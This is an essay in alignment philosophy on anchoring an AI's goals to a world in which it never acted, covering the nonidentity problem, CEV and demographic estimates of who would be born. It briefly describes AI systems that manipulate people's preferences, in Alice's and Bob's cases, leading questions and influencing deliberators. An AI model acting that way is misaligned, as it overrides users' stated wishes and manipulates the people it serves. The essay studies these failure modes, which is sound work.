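# The nonidentity problem for AI values anchored to a world in which the AI never acted

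## What does it mean to anchor an AI's values to a world in which it never acted?

Anchoring sets a powerful AI system's goal as serving the preferences people would have had if it had never acted, regardless of what they come to want after it changes the world. It is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act on human preferences. The nonidentity problem, from moral philosophy, is the difficulty of explaining how a choice can wrong people who would not have existed without it. This problem arises for anchoring because an AI powerful enough to reshape what people want will also change which people come into existence. Some of the people who live under the AI would never have existed if it had not acted, so they would have no preferences in that world for it to serve.

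### Why leave the AI out?

An AI that serves whatever people come to want can succeed by changing the world to fit their wishes or by changing the wishes themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than pressing her to eat well. It then ignores her original instruction and supports her bad habits. Alice ends up content, though her earlier self might well have called this manipulation.

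To study such cases Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time. That model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from state to state, and one reward function that scores each step. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she judges things, and let the AI's actions move $\theta$ along with the rest of the world. Different versions of the same person can now score the same step differently, and a designer has to choose whose score counts. Suppose the designer picks the person of the moment, so that the AI maximises the expected value of

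$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the AI's action and $H$ is the number of steps. In the paper's example Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and he scores his first exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each further exposure at +100. If the interaction lasts more than two steps, the best policy under this objective is to expose him every time. Nothing has malfunctioned. The later gains simply outweigh the first loss.

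Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an AI that learns its goal by questioning people could also influence their answers by asking leading questions or choosing times when they are tired.

Anchoring uses the preferences people would have had if the AI had never acted. The AI's actions can't change those preferences, so it gains nothing by using exposure to convert Bob.

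### Two histories and the people in them

The baseline world is the history that would have followed had the AI never acted, and the actual world is the history that follows from what it does. The two are identical until someone switches the AI on, after which they gradually diverge.

Let $A$ be the set of everyone who ever lives in the actual world and $B$ the set of everyone who ever lives in the baseline world. Shared people, $A\cap B$, exist in both. Baseline-only people, $B\setminus A$, would have existed had the AI never acted, but they never exist in the actual world. Missing people, $A\setminus B$, exist in the actual world and are called missing because they would never have existed in the baseline world.

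On the day the AI is switched on, everyone alive also exists in the world where it never acted. After that, the AI's actions change who meets whom and when, which changes who is conceived, so a growing share of the living population doesn't exist in that other world.

A milder gap can arise even for people who exist in both worlds. Suppose the AI cures a woman of a cancer that would have killed her in the AI's tenth year of operation. In its thirtieth year, she is alive in the actual world but long dead in the baseline world. Her baseline preferences end at her death, but an AI could still go by the last ones she had, which it couldn't do for someone who never existed in the baseline world.

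### Three things the proposal could mean

The simplest form is the snapshot anchor. Its counted group, meaning the people whose preferences fix the AI's goal, consists of everyone alive at switch-on. The AI ranks possible histories $w$ by

$$U_{\text{snapshot}}(w)=\sum_{i\in P_0} V_i(w),$$

where $P_0$ is the set of people alive at switch-on and $V_i(w)$ measures how strongly person $i$ favours $w$. The plain sum stands in for whatever method of combining preferences the designers settle on. $V_i$ can record what person $i$ wanted on the day, or what $i$ would want after ideal reflection, and a good deal hangs on which.

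If the version without reflection counts only one person's preferences, it becomes the objective that Carroll and colleagues call initial reward, which scores every step, however late, by the person's cognitive state at the start. Nothing the AI does later can alter that standard. But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, the best policy is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and he stays a conspiracy theorist. In their other case, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. If the developers fit it to his preferences at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will probably encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Anchoring to a fixed goal thus removes the AI's reason to tamper with the preferences that count, but the AI still has reason to influence living people wherever those preferences favour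 doing so.

A running anchor lets the counted preferences move. At time $t$ the AI serves what the people then alive in the baseline world would want by then:

$$U_t(w)=\sum_{i\in B_t} V_i^{t}(w),$$

with $B_t$ for the people alive in the baseline world at $t$ and $V_i^t$ for their preferences at that time. Children of the baseline world grow up and join the counted group, and the dead leave it. Charlie gets to change his mind, provided he would have done so without the AI. In exchange, the AI has to predict a history that never takes place, in enough detail to tell what its inhabitants want. Those inhabitants also become strangers to the people whose world the AI governs. Under a snapshot anchor, baseline-only people and missing people both stand outside the counted group. Under a running anchor the baseline-only people come in, with a say over a world they will never live in, and the missing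 people who do live there stay out.

A world in which this AI never acted would still contain manipulation. It would still have advertisers, governments and other laboratories. One of those laboratories may switch on its own AI, which would then shape the preferences that the anchored AI is meant to follow.

A third goal, to bring about what would have happened, sounds much like the running anchor but is very different. Suppose people in the baseline world want a cure for malaria and never find one. An AI on a running anchor supplies the cure because they want it. An AI with the third goal leaves malaria alone because malaria persists in the baseline world. It picks the history $w$ that minimises some distance $d(w,w_B)$ from the baseline history $w_B$.

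Taken literally, this goal is monstrous. It treats each person who exists in $w$ but not in $w_B$ as a departure to correct. It treats each person who exists only in $w_B$ as an absence to fill, which the AI could hardly do, since the egg and sperm that would have produced that person never met. Removing people would be far easier than supplying them. An AI that did nothing would keep the distance small at first, but then nobody would have a reason to build it, and any slip that changed a conception would give it someone to correct. A designer could soften the goal by measuring distance only in broad features such as population size or average income, so that one child in place of another makes no difference. But choosing which features matter means deciding what is valuable, and the appeal to the baseline world was meant to spare the designers that decision. The snapshot anchor and the running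 anchor are the serious candidates.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known relative of these proposals is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a snapshot anchor with a great deal of reflection built in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, proposed it as what a superintelligence should carry out. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

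CEV extends this step considerably. The superintelligence works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It acts where the extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, specifies that these are the wishes of currently existing humans, so the counted group is $P_0$.

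Yudkowsky treats agreement as a matter of degree, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also requires more consensus for the AI to steer humanity into a narrow future than to steer humanity away from one. The further an extrapolated wish is from anything the present person could understand, the less it can justify positive action, though it loses less of its force as a warning. The AI should keep options open where humanity's course depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, and should not intervene where extrapolated people still disagree, as they might about pizza toppings.

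The Arbital entry gives the example of the ancient Greeks. Had they built a superintelligence and given it their own ideals, it might have spent the rest of history arranging glorious deaths in battle. They would have needed some way to allow for moral progress they could not foresee. A seemingly simple way is to have the superintelligence predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and act on that. Arbital gives two reasons against this. The AI itself affects what that future civilisation thinks, and if the AI did nothing, people might in a thousand years have "accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains."

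The first of these reasons is also the motive for anchoring, applied in a different setting. The second is an objection to the running anchor in particular. Taking the AI out of the history removes only one source of corrupted preferences, so a running anchor would still pass on the wishes of a civilisation that had ruined its own judgement. CEV addresses this by specifying in advance that a change counts as improvement if it comes from learning facts, weighing more arguments, or understanding oneself better. An extrapolated person is therefore the same person improved in these ways, not a forecast of what she will be like in thirty years. This holds whether or not any real history would have improved her.

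The two ideas overlap somewhat, because "grown up farther together" brings some history back into extrapolated volition. People become kinder partly through each other, so Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate each person in isolation, and the AI has to model human interaction over time. But the extrapolated volition may exclude some social influences as not worth extrapolating, while a running anchor has no such filter.

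### A goal defined by a deliberation that never happens

CEV describes a goal without saying how to write it down. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, tried to specify a similar goal precisely. He was working on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers specify a process for finding out what is valuable instead of listing the values themselves. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the idea in its shortest form, defining the utility $U(w)$ of a world $w$ as how good I would judge $w$ to be after an idealised process of reflection.

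*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) replaces the vague part with a hypothetical computation. The computation searches for a mathematical model that explains data from a scan of a person's brain, then places the modelled person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power to work out what should be done. The output is the AI's utility function. In the comments on *formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong post about the proposal, Christiano added that the process probably outputs just a number, which the AI tries to control. He expected the person to make the surroundings pleasant first and then create company, perhaps copies of herself or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

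Nobody has to run the process that the definition describes. The essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to a line of mathematics such as "let $n$ be the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which fixes $n$ exactly although nobody can count that far. The AI has to reason about the likely answer, as a mathematician might estimate $n$. Christiano did not think the proposal adequately solved the control problem. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

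One commenter on LessWrong objected by imagining the brain data replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled fingerprint from which only a vast search could recover the original. The definition would still be exact, because unlimited computing power could perform the search. But an AI that could not break the hash could not infer from the definition even that torture is probably bad. Anchoring to the baseline world could fail in the same way, because there may be a fact about what people in that world would want in year sixty that the AI has no way to discover.

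Another commenter feared that the AI would influence the hypothetical person to give an answer that was easy to satisfy. The reply was that the process should take no input from the AI and deliver its result blind. But Christiano's deliberators are free to simulate the AI and watch it reason about them, and if they shape their answer to what they foresee it doing, its dispositions have some influence on the answer. The same could happen in a baseline world whose inhabitants knew about the dormant machine and thought hard about what it would do with their wishes. Even if the AI never acted, people could still react to what they expected of it.

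The definition does have one advantage over a running anchor. The AI never encounters a preference that nobody holds, because the deliberator exists by stipulation and her task is to evaluate whole worlds, including worlds full of people she has never met. The disadvantage is that the group whose preferences count consists only of her and anyone she creates. Missing people's wishes affect the result only if she decides that they should.

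### Parfit's choice between depleting and conserving

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the nonidentity problem and gave its standard example. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit 1984), a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Depletion would make life slightly better than conservation would for the next two centuries, but much worse for many centuries after that.

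Parfit shows that Depletion does not harm the people who come later, at least in the usual sense, though such harm is the obvious objection to the policy. The choice of policy changes the details of everyone's life, including whom people marry and when they conceive, and a child conceived even a month earlier or later would be a different child. Parfit assumes that after one or two centuries, nobody in the community would have existed under both policies. The people living in the depleted world have lives worth living, and they cannot complain that they would have had better lives under Conservation, because they would never have existed.

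If what is bad must be bad for someone, then Depletion's effects on future people do not make it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls this premise the person-affecting intuition. Parfit found the conclusion very implausible and rejected the premise. For cases where the same number of people would live either way, he proposed principle Q, which ranks one outcome below another if the people in it would be worse off than the people in the other, even if they are different people. Q does not cover outcomes with different numbers of people. For those, Parfit looked for a wider principle, "Theory X", which he had not yet found.

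Parfit also asked whether it matters that nobody in particular is worse off, and compared two medical programmes. One treats a condition during pregnancy and so cures 1,000 children a year of a handicap. The other warns women with a different condition to delay conceiving for two months, so that each year 1,000 healthy children are born instead of 1,000 different children with the same handicap. Cancelling the pregnancy programme would leave particular children worse off than they would have been, but cancelling the warnings would not, because the handicapped children would never have existed if their mothers had waited. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile and called this the No-Difference View.

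Some other philosophers accept that choices like Depletion are not wrong. Others hold that a choice can wrong a person without making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open.

### From harm to a missing preference

Imagine a woman, Ines, who is born in the AI's thirtieth year and would never have existed without the AI. At forty she objects to a dam that the AI is considering for the valley where she lives.

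Applied to Ines, Parfit's problem is whether the AI wronged her by acting as it has since the day of the switch. Her life is worth living and she would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say that she is worse off. Anchoring raises the different question of how much weight her objection to the dam has in the AI's goal. Under a running anchor, that weight depends on her term in the sum, $V_i^{t}(w)$ with Ines as $i$. But the sum runs over $B_t$, and she is not in $B_t$, so her term is undefined. A term of zero would mean that she did not care about the dam either way.

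Her actual opinion is easy to learn, since she states it openly. Anchoring deliberately excludes it because the AI has had forty years to influence it.

Ines has no level of welfare in a world without her, but Parfit's argument does not need one. He reaches the verdict "not worse for her" whether he assumes that causing people to exist can benefit them or that it cannot. A rule that builds a goal out of individual preferences does need a figure for her in that world, or an instruction for what to do without one.

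The remedies for the harm problem fail here for the same reason. An AI could apply Q and give Ines's quality of life the same importance as that of whoever would have lived in her place. It would then know how well her life was going, but not what she would have wanted in the baseline world. Designers could let quality of life decide what the AI does, but that would replace the goal of serving preferences, which anchoring was supposed to protect, with the goal of promoting welfare. The No-Difference View does not help either, because one can believe that Ines matters exactly as much as anyone else and still have no baseline preference to enter for her. A philosopher who sees nothing wrong with Depletion has settled the question of harm but still hasn't said what the AI should do about the dam.

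Ines may still get her way, because people in the counted group can want good things for strangers and may not want anyone's valley flooded against the wishes of those who live there. The AI would then be acting on their preference about her. If they cared more about the electricity, the AI would not weigh her objection against their preference.

The gap does not depend on anyone's life going badly. Depletion troubles us because people in the distant future live much worse than others would have lived in their place. Suppose instead that the AI has made every life in the valley better than any life in the baseline world. Quality of life is then no lower than it would have been, but Ines still has no preference in the world from which the AI takes its goal.

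## How does an AI's acting change who is born, and how quickly?

Ines, who objects to the dam, has no baseline preferences because her parents would not have conceived her if the AI had stayed off. How common people like her become depends on how easily an outside event can change which child a couple conceives, and on how fast such changes spread.

### Why a small delay means a different child

According to what Parfit calls the time-dependence claim, anyone whose parents had not conceived them when they did would never have existed. A person grows from one egg and one sperm cell, and the sperm cell is one of millions. If a couple conceived a few seconds earlier or later, Parfit thinks a different sperm cell would almost certainly fertilise the egg. The child would then have the same genes from its mother but a different selection from its father. Neither kind of cell survives for long,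 so a longer delay would change the egg as well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence.

Parfit offered a weaker version of his argument, on which a person would never have existed if his parents had not conceived him within a month of the actual time. This version does not depend on whether a child from the same egg and a different sperm cell would be the same person. The claim is about what would in fact have happened, so Parfit argues that even philosophers who think the same person could have had other origins should accept it.

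For anchoring, the choice of version affects how soon missing people appear. If a delay of seconds is enough to change who is conceived, an AI that keeps a couple talking for one more minute can change which child they have. If it takes a delay of a month, most small disturbances seem to make no difference to who is born. But even then a short delay can matter, because couples do not conceive every time they try. A couple kept apart on the one evening that would have led to a pregnancy may not conceive until the next month, from another egg.

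### One changed shift

Suppose a hospital uses the AI to plan its nurses' shifts, and the AI moves a nurse, Marta, from Thursday night to Wednesday night just to fill a gap in the rota. In the baseline world, she is at home on Wednesday, and she and her husband conceive a daughter. In the actual world, she is at work that night, and they conceive a son on Friday. The son is a missing person, and the daughter is a baseline-only person.

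Other people's lives begin to change before the son is born. Marta's leave starts on a different date, so a colleague covers different nights and is at home on different evenings. After the birth, the baby wakes the couple upstairs at 3 a.m. When he is five, he gives a classmate chickenpox, and the classmate's parents cancel a weekend away. Some of these people are trying for a child, and if seconds matter, almost any change to their evenings will change which child they conceive. Marta's later children will also be different people, because she will conceive them at different times.

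At twenty-six the son marries a woman who married someone else in the baseline world. None of the children she would have had in that marriage will exist. The man she would have married finds another partner or stays single, so he has different children or none. This effect takes decades, but it doesn't depend on whether the time of conception shifts by seconds or months, because a different father means a different child on either version of Parfit's claim.

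The change in who is born is also permanent, unlike changes in prices, laws or fashions, which can differ between two histories and later match again. If someone does not exist in the baseline world, none of their children can exist there either.

### How fast the changes spread

Parfit compares the spread of changed births to ripples in a pool, and suggests that after one or two centuries the two histories would have no living people in common. People conceived just before the AI starts acting exist in both histories and can live for about a hundred years. A complete turnover within one century would therefore require nearly all births to change almost at once. If the turnover takes two centuries, births could take a hundred years to diverge fully.

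A toy calculation shows how the speed depends on the number of conceptions the AI changes directly. Suppose it changes 1,000 in its first year, and each changed conception leads to three more among other couples the following year. The annual number of changed conceptions then triples every year. UN projections reported by the Turkish newspaper Sözcü in *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* put worldwide births in 2026 at about 132.5 million. At that rate, the changes would reach all of them in about eleven years. If the AI directly affects one conception in ten from the beginning, this would take just over two years.

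If the knock-on effects are much weaker and the annual number grows by only 10% a year, the narrow start takes over 120 years and the broad start about 24. These growth rates are invented, and the true one can't be measured because nobody can observe births in the baseline world. But the AI's initial reach clearly matters a great deal, and designers can estimate it.

Parfit says in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that when British television closed down an hour early during the 1974 miners' strike, this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He offers no count, but it is hard to see how a change to so many people's evenings could have left the timing of every conception the same.

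Deployed software can affect who is born in similar ways. A chatbot or video feed can change when its users go to bed, and can do so every night rather than only for the length of a strike. Dating apps affect who meets whom, which can change who is born even if shifting conception by a few seconds does not. The more couples such systems reach, the safer it is to assume that nearly all births soon differ.

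Anchoring is meant for an AI powerful enough to govern. The best guess seems to be that within a few years of such an AI starting to act, nearly all the children being born would be different people from those who would have been born if it had never acted. A system that twenty researchers use in a closed laboratory might take far longer to have this effect.

### What share of the population would be missing?

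Let $q(u)$ be the share of births in year $u$ after switch-on that differ from the births of the baseline world. The share of the living population that consists of missing people at time $t$ is then

$$m(t)=\frac{1}{N(t)}\int_0^t q(u)\,n(u,t)\,du,$$

where $N(t)$ is the population at time $t$ and $n(u,t)$ counts the people born in year $u$ who are still alive at $t$. If every birth differs from the start, $q(u)=1$ throughout and $m(t)$ is simply the share of the population younger than $t$ years. That share can be estimated from ordinary population projections.

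The standard source for population figures is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which is still the current edition. Our World in Data's *Population & Demography* lists the next update for July 2027. Suppose the AI starts acting in mid-2025, to match the published years. Liu's *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (2024) gives the UN counts of young people by age, and the Population Institute's *8 billion population projections* (2025) gives UN totals of about 8.5 billion people for 2030 and 9.6 billion for 2050.

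Interpolating between those years gives about 1.29 billion people under ten in 2035, or about 15% of a population of some 8.8 billion. In 2050, 3.25 billion people, or 34% of the population, will be under 25.

In 2075, fifty years after the AI started, roughly 60% of the people alive will have been born after it started. About 3.06 billion people should be under 25 then, halfway between the UN figures for that age group in 2050 and 2100. People aged 25 to 49 will be the survivors of the 3.25 billion who were under 25 in 2050, and the estimate allows for some deaths among them. World population should be about 10.2 billion, since the United Nations (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

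The UN projections stop at 2100, so they don't cover the date a hundred years after the switch. But anyone born before the switch and still alive by then would be at least a hundred. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* puts that age group at 0.01% of the world's people in 2026. Even if that share grew fiftyfold, over 99% of the population would have been born after the switch.

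The table compares these shares with two slower cases. In the first, no births differ for five years, and then all do. In the second, the share of births that differ rises steadily from zero to 100% over a century, which fits the slower end of Parfit's range.

| Years after the AI starts | All births differ at once | All births differ after five years | Differing share climbs over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
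| 10 | 15% | 7% | under 1% |
| 25 | 34% | 27% | 4% |
| 50 | about 60% | about 55% | about 15% |
| 100 | over 99% | nearly everyone | more than half |

If the AI's effects spread slowly, this makes a large difference for the first two generations. After 25 years, one person in twenty-five would be someone who would not have been born had the AI never acted, compared with a third of humanity if the effects spread quickly. A slow spread only postpones the problem, though, and a five-year delay hardly matters by the fiftieth year.

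All these figures are slightly too high, because identity depends on conception, not birth. On the day of the switch, women are already carrying most of the children who will be born over the next nine months, roughly 100 million of them. Those children are shared people even though they are born after the AI starts. Excluding them lowers the figures for the first fast case by about one percentage point at both ten and 25 years.

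Birth rates may also fall faster than the UN's medium projection assumes. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cites a UN low-birth-rate scenario in which world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053. Almost all of the shortfall by 2050, relative to the medium projection, would be people under 25. In that scenario, if every birth differed from the start, the missing share after 25 years would be about 29% instead of 34%.

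The AI could itself change these figures. The UN bases its projections on past demographic trends, which include no AI that cures the diseases of old age. Such an AI would keep more of the people alive when it was switched on from dying, so missing people's share of the population would rise more slowly. If the AI led people to have more children, that share would rise faster.

Countries also vary widely around the world average. In 2026, 46% of people in Niger are under fifteen, compared with 11% in Japan, according to Visic. If an AI had started acting in mid-2011 and changed nearly all births from the outset, close to half the people now in Niger would exist only because it acted, compared with only about one in nine in Japan.

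### Never built, built but idle, or stopped today

So far we have assumed that the two histories diverge when someone switches the AI on. Designers could define the baseline differently, and their definition determines the date the histories diverge, $d$. If changed births spread quickly, the missing people at time $t$ are roughly those alive at $t$ who were conceived after $d$.

If the baseline is a world in which the AI was never built, differences in who is born can begin years before the system runs. Building a powerful AI moves engineers between cities, requires new data centres and draws investment away from other things. Two employees who meet at the laboratory may have a child before the AI is switched on, and that child does not exist in the world where nobody built the AI.

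If the project began ten years before switch-on and its effects spread at once, every child then under ten would be missing, which is about 1.3 billion children if switch-on is in mid-2025. The true number would not be zero, but it would probably be much lower, because a project that starts with a few dozen staff has little reach in its early years.

Under "built but idle", the histories stay identical up to the moment when the AI would have started, so everyone alive at that moment also exists in the baseline. This wording is the closest to "never acted", and it fits the definitions used so far. But a modern system acts before its official launch, for instance by answering testers' questions, and each answer can change what somebody does that evening. The designers also have to say why the machine is idle, because the reason affects who is born in the baseline. If it broke down, its engineers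 would spend the next weeks trying to repair it, while a government ban would send them home.

If "today" in "stopped today" means a fixed date, the baseline works like the idle baseline with a later starting point. If "today" always means the current date, then $d=t$ and no living person is ever missing from the baseline world. Ines, at forty, exists both in the actual world and in a world where the AI stops that morning, so her objection to the dam would count.

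But that objection comes from a person whose opinions the AI has had forty years to influence, and stopping the AI today does not undo that influence. If the baseline date moves forward every day, the AI can benefit tomorrow from changing what people want today, so it still has an incentive to do so. The world in which the AI suddenly stops may also be a poor place to look for settled preferences, because after seventy years its hospitals and power stations may depend on the AI, and most of its inhabitants would want the AI back.

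If an AI project began ten years before switch-on and its effects on who is born spread immediately, then ten years after switch-on about 30% of the population would not exist in a "never built" baseline. The share is 15% for "built but idle" and zero for a "stopped today" baseline that moves forward with the date. A designer might not notice the difference in phrasing, but whether about 2.6 billion people, 1.3 billion or none lack baseline preferences depends on it.

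### What could the AI know about the people who are never born?

A running anchor depends on the preferences of baseline-only people, so the AI has to predict something about them. For the first year it could predict a fair amount. Sözcü's figures for 2026 put about 23 million of the year's 132.5 million births in India, and Visic's table for the same year has slightly more boys than girls among the under-fives. Both patterns would probably be much the same without the AI. The AI could also describe the range of children a particular couple might have, since any child would combine their genes and probably grow up speaking their language.

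An AI could hardly ever identify the child who would have been born if it had never acted. To do that, it would have to predict the moment of conception and which of millions of sperm cells would have fertilized the egg, in a history nobody can observe. By the next generation, it would not know who the parents would have been either.

Even the size of the population becomes uncertain over time. The UN's main projection for 2100 is 10.2 billion people, while the low-birth scenario that Wood Mackenzie cites has 7.0 billion. An AI estimating the preferences of people in the baseline world in that year might not know whether about three billion of them exist.

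Yudkowsky's term for this kind of unpredictability is "spread". In his account of CEV, it describes cases where what a person would want becomes unpredictable, intractable or random. His example is somebody with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, where the uncertainty might come from quantum events, unknown facts, or a calculation too long to carry out. He applies the term to the wishes of people who exist, but a running anchor also adds spread about which people exist.

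Some of this uncertainty cancels out. The running anchor adds up preferences, and an AI can estimate a sum without knowing its individual terms, much as an insurer can predict next year's claims without knowing who will crash. Suppose $n$ unknown people each assign some value to a policy, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$ between any two of them. The variance of their average is

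$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n}+\rho\right).$$

If their opinions are independent ($\rho=0$), the standard deviation of the average for 130 million people is less than a ten-thousandth of $\sigma$, and the AI could ignore which children were born. But people who grow up together share wars, schools and religions, so their opinions are correlated. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of $\sigma$, over a thousand times larger than if opinions were independent, and adding more people barely reduces it.

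The AI can therefore be confident that baseline-only people would want clean water, because nearly anyone would. It can be much less confident about what they would think of eating meat or having a king, since those opinions could depend on whether the founder of some movement was born.

If spread is so high that humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky says an early version of the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

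CEV's rule of keeping options open until people decide makes sense because those people are alive and will eventually decide. Under a running anchor, the decision may belong to people who exist only in a history that never happens. In that case, the AI will never get their decision, however long it keeps the options open.

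## Which people's preferences could the AI count?

The snapshot anchor and the running anchor each define a counted group, and at least three other groups are possible. Imagine an island with 100 inhabitants on the day someone switches on an AI to govern it. Policy X keeps the forest around the island's only bay, and policy Y clears the forest to build a harbour. On that day, 52 inhabitants prefer X and 48 prefer Y.

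Thirty years later, half of them have died, and the same fifty survivors are alive in both worlds. None of the survivors has changed sides, so 22 prefer X and 28 prefer Y. The baseline world also has seventy people born since the switch, of whom 45 prefer X and 25 prefer Y. The actual world instead has eighty people born since the switch, none of whom exists in the baseline world, and 16 of them prefer X and 64 prefer Y. Suppose everyone cares equally strongly, so that adding up preferences is the same as counting the people on each side.

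| Whose preferences count | People counted | For X | For Y | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive at switch-on | 100 | 52 | 48 | X |
| Shared people still living | 50 | 22 | 28 | Y |
| The whole baseline population | 120 | 67 | 53 | X |
| The whole actual population | 130 | 38 | 92 | Y |
| Everyone alive in either world | 200 | 83 | 117 | Y |

Under the snapshot anchor, the AI counts everyone who was alive at switch-on, including those who have since died. Excluding the dead is enough to change the result from X to Y, because 30 of X's original supporters have died and only 20 of Y's have. Under the running anchor, the AI counts the baseline population. The last two rows include the missing people, who have no baseline preferences, so the figures use their actual opinions. A designer could instead give each missing person a stand-in, someone in the baseline world who is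 treated as representing them.

The example is built so that the rules give different answers. They would all give the same answer on many questions, such as whether people should have clean water. But where their answers differ, a designer who could guess people's opinions in advance could get the policy she wanted just by choosing whose preferences count.

### Four positions in population ethics

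Philosophers have standard positions on whose interests matter when a choice affects who will exist. Presentism counts only people who exist at the time of the choice. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option the chooser takes. Actualism counts only people who exist at some time in the actual world, including those not yet born. Possibilism counts everyone who would exist under at least one of the options.

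In *What is Moral Actualism?*, Bax (2023) illustrates the appeal of actualism with two women who could each take a promotion in New York. Sofia, who intends to have a child, stays in Manchester, partly so that her daughter will grow up near her grandparents. Kalani goes to New York and puts off having children, so the child she would have conceived in Liverpool never exists. It seems natural for Sofia to consider her daughter's interests, but odd for Kalani's neighbour to tell her that moving was bad for the baby she didn't have. Gustafsson (2024) recounts in *The Need for Merely Possible People* that the philosopher W. V. Quine similarly wanted to respect the future interests of the unborn, "but only of future actual people."

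*Actualism* and *possibilism* are also the names of rival views in a different debate, about whether you should choose in light of what you would do later or what you could do later. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), you could go to an ex-partner's wedding and be pleasant, but if you went you would get drunk and ruin it. "Merely possible person" is ambiguous too. The blog post *How important is population ethics* (2014) uses it for anyone whose future existence depends on what we do now, which on the day of the switch covers both the seventy baseline newcomers and the eighty actual ones. Gustafsson uses it only for people who never exist, which here means the seventy.

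All four positions have awkward results, and any other theory probably would too. Arrhenius (2000) proposed several conditions for an acceptable theory of population, each logically weak and intuitively appealing, and proved that no theory satisfies them all.

Most of the rules in the table resemble one of these positions. Counting everyone alive at switch-on is presentism applied once and never updated. Counting shared people is necessitarianism if the only choice is whether to let the AI act, although the table's rule also excludes people who have died. Counting the actual population is actualism, and counting everyone in either world is possibilism, except that both rules include only people alive at the time. An AI has countless options, each leading to different births, so a full possibilist would have to count people from all of those histories, not just two.

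No standard position matches the running anchor. It counts the people of one particular option, and that option is the one nobody took.

The resemblances also depend on treating everything the AI ever does as a single choice made on the day of the switch. When the AI considers the dam, Ines is forty years old, and she will exist whether or not the AI builds it. If the designers applied presentism, necessitarianism, actualism or possibilism to the choice about the dam, each would count her preferences. Even Bax, who defends a form of presentism, holds only that duties to future people begin once those people exist. Ines's preferences are left out because the designers start from the AI's first choice rather than the choice about the dam.

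They do this to exclude the AI's influence on her opinions. But philosophers developed these positions to settle whose *interests* matter. Ines has an interest in keeping her home no matter how she formed her opinions, whereas her opinion about the dam may count for less if the AI talked her into it.

### Nobody there to complain

Under the running anchor, the AI keeps the forest only because it counts the preferences of the seventy baseline-only islanders. The shared people alone would choose the harbour by 28 to 22. Why should people who never exist decide what happens to the bay?

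The obvious objection is that ignoring people who are never born wrongs nobody. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create Eve, who would live sixty happy years without making anyone else worse off. If you don't press it, Eve never exists, and Pummer says that there can be no "ghostly" complaints against you. Arbital gives a similar reason for leaving the dead out of CEV. If the designers leave out the physicist Leo Szilard, who unlike Eve did once live, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us." Very young children and uncontacted tribes can't object either, but Arbital includes them, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. That reason favours counting missing people like Ines over people who are never born.

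One could reply that never existing is bad for a person who would have been happy. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, accepts that a happy life is better for the person who lives it than never existing, but holds that this is true only in worlds where the person exists. On this view, it is true in the baseline world that the daughter of Marta, the nurse, is better off for having been born, but this is not true in the actual world, where she never exists, so the AI has no loss to answer for.

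Spencer points out that a person can prefer a world in which she never exists to the world she lives in, although she has no preferences in that world. The running anchor needs this point, which implies that an islander in the baseline world can have a definite preference about the actual world's forest. Her preference makes sense, even though nobody in the actual world is worse off if the AI disregards it.

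### Voices from another world

Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, asked in *Voices from Another World* (2007) whether we must respect the interests of people who do not exist and never will. He attacked actualism with a case that Bax retells. Kate has to create either Jack or Jane. Either would be relentlessly miserable and would rather not exist, and Kate doesn't mind which she creates. If she creates Jack, then under actualism only Kate and Jack count. Creating Jane would have been better for Jack and no worse for Kate, so Kate ought to have created Jane. If she creates Jane, the same reasoning shows that she ought to have created Jack, so she does the wrong thing whichever she creates.

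An actualist might answer that the two options are equally bad, so Kate may take either. But defending the creation of Jack by saying that it spared Jane treats Jane's interests as a reason, even though Jane never exists. Bax explains that this defence of actualism is therefore inconsistent with it.

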